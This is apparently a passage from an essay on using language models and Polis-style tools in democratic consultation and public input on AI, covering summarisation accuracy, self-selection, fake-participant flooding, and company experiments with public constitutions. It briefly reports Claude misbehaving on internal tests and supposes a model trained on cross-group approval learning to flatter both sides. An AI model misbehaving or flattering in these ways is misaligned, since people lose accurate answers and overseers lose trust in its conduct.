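All of these projects depend on the language model representing people's comments fairly. The AI Objectives Institute tested this on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Of the 529 claims that the software extracted, reviewers removed 26 (4.91%) or flagged them as inaccurate or misfiled. After corrections, they had removed 15 (2.84%). The model also used the word "convict," which the people it was describing avoid. Across its reports up to May 2024, the institute found that as many as 10% of the extracted opinions repeated others or were filed under the wrong topic.

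Those are fairly good numbers for GPT-4, which is now long out of date, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the test checked only whether the claims in the report were right. It didn't measure how much of what people said the report left out, which is the more serious worry for anyone with an unusual view.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), the philosophers Lazar and Manuali collect evidence that this worry is justified. Language models tend to reproduce the most frequent points and do worse at picking out rare but important ones. A summary could therefore miss the one brilliant idea in a consultation, or the few people warning that a policy would seriously harm them. Models also struggle to combine points scattered across a long text. Researchers who used them to summarize comments to a US government agency found that the summaries often changed the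 meaning in small but significant ways.

Talk to the City avoids part of this problem because it extracts opinions before summarizing them, so a rare opinion can get its own dot even if nobody else shares it. But rare opinions can still be lost when the tool summarizes each cluster. If only six of the 600 opinions in a cluster describe a particular harm, a summary of a few sentences will very likely leave them out. A reader may still find them by exploring the dots, but a busy official who reads only the labels won't.

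The convener's settings also affect what the report shows. With thirty clusters, those six opinions might be part of a small group with its own label, but with ten they would be absorbed into a broad one. The institute lets conveners choose the number of clusters, suggest the main themes, edit the instructions to the model and decide how aggressively to merge similar opinions. Two conveners acting in good faith could therefore produce noticeably different reports from the same comments. A simple safeguard would be to run the analysis several times with different settings and publish which findings appear each time.

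Another useful check is to ask people how well a model has represented them. Lazar and Manuali discuss a 2025 experiment by Fish and colleagues, *Generative Social Choice*, in which a language model wrote statements to represent participants' views on abortion policy. In the experiment, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally." That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but about one in six felt less well represented, and Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be pickier if a real law depended on the result.

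### Should a language model stand between citizens and decisions?

Besides questioning accuracy, Lazar and Manuali argue that one purpose of democracy is to give the losers a reason to accept the outcome. People who lose a majority vote can see how it happened and check the count. When a language model turns thousands of comments into a few findings, nobody can inspect the reasoning in the same way, and running the model again may give a different result. People whom the summary disfavors can easily dispute it, which gives them a reason to reject any decision based on it. If the stakes were high, people would also have an incentive to manipulate the model through their comments.

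They accept that human summarizers are biased too, but argue that a model should meet a higher standard. In their view, officials can be held accountable for errors and the biases of many officials may partly cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias in thousands of consultations. That last risk is real, but the other two points are weaker than they look. A government can still hold the official who commissioned a model's summary responsible for it, and the biases of human readers don't reliably cancel out within a single consultation if only three or four people read the comments.

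They conclude that language models should stay "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes" but could strengthen informal public debate. Anno's manifesto is mostly consistent with this, because he chose which suggestions to adopt and voters could reject him for his choices. He told Schneier and Sanders that he knows the tools may be biased, and that he uses them to find a wide range of views, not to count votes. Tokyo's 2050 consultation is closer to formal decision-making, since a government was using the method to prepare its own strategy.

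The main reply to the objection is that readers don't have to trust the summary, because they can check it against what people said. Talk to the City links its claims to quotations from the original comments, and conveners can publish all the data behind a report. Team Mirai publishes its interviews in anonymous form. Its summary of the interviews about shrinking parliament condenses more than 36,000 messages into thirteen findings, with dozens of citations.

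Links from findings to the original comments are a good way to catch invented or distorted opinions, but a much weaker way to catch omissions. If the model left out a comment, no finding links to it, and a reader could discover it only by reading all the comments, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

There are easier ways to check, though. A convener could draw a hundred comments at random, have people read them, and count how many of the points appear in the report. Participants could also look up their own comments and object if the report had misread or dropped them. That would divide the checking among thousands of people who each know what they meant. Neither check would make a summary as transparent as a vote count, but both would give people who feel ignored a way to prove that the report left out their views.

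## Whose voices are heard, and public input on AI

Even a perfect summary of a consultation covers only the people who took part. An open call attracts people who hear about it, care about the subject and have time to answer, and they may think quite differently from everyone else. More responses don't correct this bias, because it comes from who chooses to answer.

Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, and 40% of them want to close the main street to cars. Supporters are more eager to answer an open call for comments, so 15% of them respond, compared with 5% of everyone else. The town receives 6,000 responses in favor and 3,000 against, and concludes that two thirds of residents want the closure. If more advertising doubles both response rates, the town gets 18,000 responses and reaches the same wrong conclusion. A random sample of 400 residents, if they all replied, would usually show support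 between 35% and 45%.

If a share p of the public holds a view, and those people are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, they will make up about kp / (kp + 1 − p) of the responses. This share doesn't depend on the total number of responses, so extra turnout makes the responses more representative only if it brings k closer to 1, which means reaching the people who ignored the first call.

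Real random samples are messier than this one, because many people ignore the invitation. Quotas can restore the right mix of ages and incomes, but the people who accept may still be unusually interested in the subject.

### Who takes part

A consultation about AI that recruits people through an AI product would probably understate the public's worry. A survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives some idea of how large the error could be. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans from the polling company YouGov's online panel, using quotas and weights to match the population. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The heaviest users, about 6% of Americans, were more likely to be young, male, urban, employed and college-educated.

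Anthropic ran something close to that in December 2025, when it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer. *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on these conversations, which were in 70 languages with people from 159 countries. It covers more people than the survey, but they were all Claude users who chose to take part. Job loss and dependence on AI were among the top fears in both projects, so the interviews found the main worries, but they couldn't show how common those worries are among people who don't use Claude.

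Tang disputes the idea that online platforms mostly attract young technical people. In a July 2025 interview, a journalist doubted that older Japanese voters would ever look at open-source policymaking. Tang replied that 17-year-olds and 70-year-olds are the most active users of Taiwan's platforms, partly because grandparents support their grandchildren's ideas, such as banning plastic straws from takeout bubble tea.

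Tang gave no figures for this, and checking it would require comparing participants' ages with the census. Even if Tang is right, people between those ages, many of whom have jobs and small children, take part less. And a 70-year-old who debates policy online may have little in common with other 70-year-olds.

### Flooding a consultation

Organized groups can also skew a consultation on purpose, by sending in their supporters or inventing participants. Language models make it easier to invent participants. A campaign once had to copy and paste the same letter, which staff could spot, but a model can write ten thousand versions in different words. Tang said in *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast* (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, early 2024) that AI could already imitate people well enough to get past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots.

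The damage depends on the software. On a Talk to the City map, a flood of similar comments produces a large cluster that looks like a major public concern. Polis's bridging score multiplies the support from each opinion group. If 100 fake accounts vote alike and the software treats them as a separate group, their disagreement cuts any statement's score to about a hundredth of what it would have been, however popular the statement is with everyone else.

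Checking phone numbers, as Taiwan does, makes fake accounts harder to create but doesn't stop a campaign from mobilizing real people. Sortition protects against both problems much better, because the convener decides whom to invite.

### Looking for ideas instead of counting heads

Defenders of open calls can reply that they want to find ideas and arguments, and don't need to know how many people hold them. A single resident can point out that the route of a proposed cycle path floods every winter, and if that is correct, it doesn't matter whether the resident is typical.

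This is a good defense of using open calls to set an agenda, find mistakes in a draft or collect options for a later vote. It covers most of what Anno did with his manifesto. Flooding also does less harm in these uses, because a thousand copies of an argument still count as one, though they may make other arguments harder to find.

The defense doesn't cover claims that most residents want something, that one issue matters more than another, or that both sides agree, because those claims depend on who took part. A convener can easily go from gathering ideas to making such claims, as Warren County's elected head did when citing the percentage of positive feedback on the riverfront. Self-selection also limits the search for ideas, because people who never hear about a consultation may know things that no participant does.

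One solution is to combine an open online stage with a citizens' assembly, as in the consultations Goldberg and colleagues describe. The broader public first gives its views online, and the assembly then deliberates in person. The assembly, which is more representative, can weigh the arguments raised online.

### Taiwan's assembly on deepfake advertising

Taiwan's government used sortition in March 2024 for an online assembly about false information, including scam advertisements with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. In the podcast interview, Tang explained how such a process works. The government contacts a random sample of people, asks them all the same questions and lets them raise their own concerns. Its text messages come from the number 111, which scammers can't forge, so people can trust the invitation. Those who volunteer to talk join groups of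 ten that include a mix of views and some people whose positions might bring the others together.

Tang (2026) reports in *Democratization* that after the assembly, the government published draft laws in May, parliament passed them by July, and deepfake advertisements disappeared from social media in Taiwan. If this is right, the assembly had a much clearer result than most consultations on AI.

The speed is impressive, but it may mean that the government already wanted to act and the assembly gave it support. Tang doesn't identify which parts of the law came from participants. Tang also doesn't say how many advertisements there were before and after the law, which would be the obvious way to check such a sweeping claim.

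### Writing rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains Claude partly through Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, the "constitution", to guide the model's behavior. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to see whether members of the public could write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

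They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data. They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, they assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much. But the other 42% hadn't, and Anthropic's later survey suggests that people with little experience of AI are more worried about it.

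Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation reduced the list to 275 statements. Huang and colleagues then selected statements in order of bridging score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, which slightly fewer than half of the statements reached.

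Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model might refuse to answer. These results show that public input needn't make a model worse, but the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed the public's wishes.

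*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, but that is not quite right. The software found two opinion groups, and a statement needed strong support in both. If support was equal in both groups, about 85% of each had to agree for the statement to reach the cutoff. But the method protects only the groups that the software finds. If a religious minority made up 10% of each group and unanimously rejected a statement that 95% of everyone else supported, the statement would score about 0.73 and still enter the constitution.

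The experiment had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's products than some accounts suggest. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, most of the principles in the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024, were the same ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. Anthropic added one principle based on the public's input, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and credits it with reducing stereotype bias. Plurality overstates the public's role when it claims that Claude 3 "sourced the constitution used to steer model behavior using Polis."

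The Recursive Public project, also from 2023, asked participants the broader question of what AI policy should deal with first. According to Lazar and Manuali, it built on vTaiwan and used Polis to collect views, a language model to summarize the arguments, and Talk to the City to map them. This produced a list of priorities, and participants then repeated the process to write guidelines on one of them. Choosing the subject gave them more control than Anthropic's participants had. But no AI company or government had to act on the guidelines, and Lazar and Manuali mention no decision that changed because of them.

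### What the companies do now

OpenAI has asked people to react to its Model Spec, a set of rules it had already written for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions early pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed.

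Those changes affected a rulebook that OpenAI was using, so they matter more than an experiment with a research model. But the broad agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is easier to agree with a finished document than to think of what it leaves out. OpenAI also decided which objections to accept. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

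Anthropic now collects far more public opinion than it did in 2023, but the effect on Claude is less obvious. Its report on the survey of nearly 52,000 Americans mentions no changes to Claude. The report describes Anthropic's policy proposals, such as mandatory independent safety tests, as relevant to the findings, but doesn't say that the findings shaped them.

A much smaller exercise had a more concrete result. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, from May 2026, describes meetings with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, although Anthropic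 hasn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing.

This supports the case for looking for ideas, since the suggestion was worth testing even if few people shared it. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, so it can't learn from the meetings what religious people in general, let alone the public, would want Claude to do. It says only that the meetings "might inform" Claude's constitution.

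### Training AI on agreement between opponents

Tang wants the public to have continuous input into how AI develops. Tang would put AI "into the loop of humanity", where people deliberate and AI helps them listen to each other and coordinate. The more common idea of a "human in the loop" is that an AI system does the work and a person checks it.

In *Democratization*, Tang argues that owning the computers doesn't give a country control over AI if the models still follow values chosen in Silicon Valley or Beijing. Tang wants co-ops, advocacy groups and other organizations outside both government and ordinary business to audit AI models. Countries could then refuse to use models that harm their societies.

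Tang proposes training models with reinforcement learning from community feedback. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, individuals rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Tang would instead reward answers that people from opposing groups approve of. For example, a model might draft a note on a misleading post, people with different politics would rate it, and the model would learn from notes that people on both sides supported.

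The inspiration is Community Notes on X, which tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to one side. A simplified version of the calculation is:

- rating = quality + slant × position

A rater's position is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Suppose raters on the left give one note an average of 0.9 and raters on the right give it 0.1, so its quality is 0.5 and its slant is −0.4. Both sides give a second note 0.7, so its quality is 0.7 and its slant is zero. If 80% of the raters are on the left, the first note averages 0.74 and the second 0.70, but the second ranks higher because its quality score is higher.

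This corrects for one kind of self-selection, because having more raters no longer gives one side much of an advantage. It can't account for the views of people who never rate notes, or for disagreements that don't fit on a left-right spectrum.

The ranking method has been tested in the real world on a large scale. Plurality reports that hundreds of millions of people see content from Community Notes each week, and cites research finding that the notes encouraged people to explore more diverse political information than earlier moderation methods did. In July 2025 Tang said that X had opened note writing to competing AI models, while people still rated the notes. Tang described training models on those ratings as a future step. Anthropic's 2023 experiment is partial evidence that this could work, since it trained a model on principles that two opinion groups supported. However, the participants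 voted on general rules and did not rate the model's answers.

The training could also fail in ways that the ranking doesn't. Both sides may reject an unwelcome truth, or approve a vague answer that avoids the question. Tang worries that today's AI assistants flatter their users, but a model rewarded for pleasing two groups could learn to flatter both. Before anyone relied on the method, researchers would need to check whether answers became more accurate as well as more widely accepted.

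### Who controls the question and the answer

All of these methods leave a great deal of power with the convener. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They could influence how the chatbot behaved but were not asked whether Anthropic should build it. Moderators also removed statements that Anthropic's training method couldn't put into practice, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That was reasonable for the experiment, but the company's technical choices therefore limited what the public could ask for.

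A broader question can bring out demands that asking people for chatbot rules would miss. When Anthropic asked Americans in 2025 what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 27% chose slowing development for safety.

More elaborate processes don't necessarily give participants more control. Lazar and Manuali describe a 2023 project by Konya and colleagues in which the public discussed and voted on policies in several rounds. Between rounds, the organizers chose which proposals went forward and which experts refined them.

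The convener can also ignore the result. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, notes a common complaint that citizens can't trace what happened to their recommendations. Goldberg and colleagues add that these consultations are too often one-off experiments, which staff changes or a lack of political will can easily end. Nishio has remarked that such listening benefits the listener. The convener gets useful information, and may look more democratic, even if the people who supplied it get nothing back. Lazar and Manuali mention that some critics dismiss company-funded projects as "democracy-washing" for this reason, though they themselves judge the projects on their merits.

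Tang's remedy is an "engagement contract", in which conveners commit in advance to how people's input will affect decisions and whom it will affect. At a workshop in Tokyo in 2026, Tang said that conveners who take up a lot of people's time can't just hand them a summary and suggest meeting again in five years. Tang also wants governments to rule out some actions beforehand, such as censoring everything online, even if a popular vote supports them.

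For an AI company, such a contract could name the rules that are open to change, the level of support that would trigger a change, and a date for explaining any refusals. Weinberg suggests that independent auditors help compare public input with later decisions, which would make a broken promise easier to spot. It would also be better if someone other than the company set the question. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.
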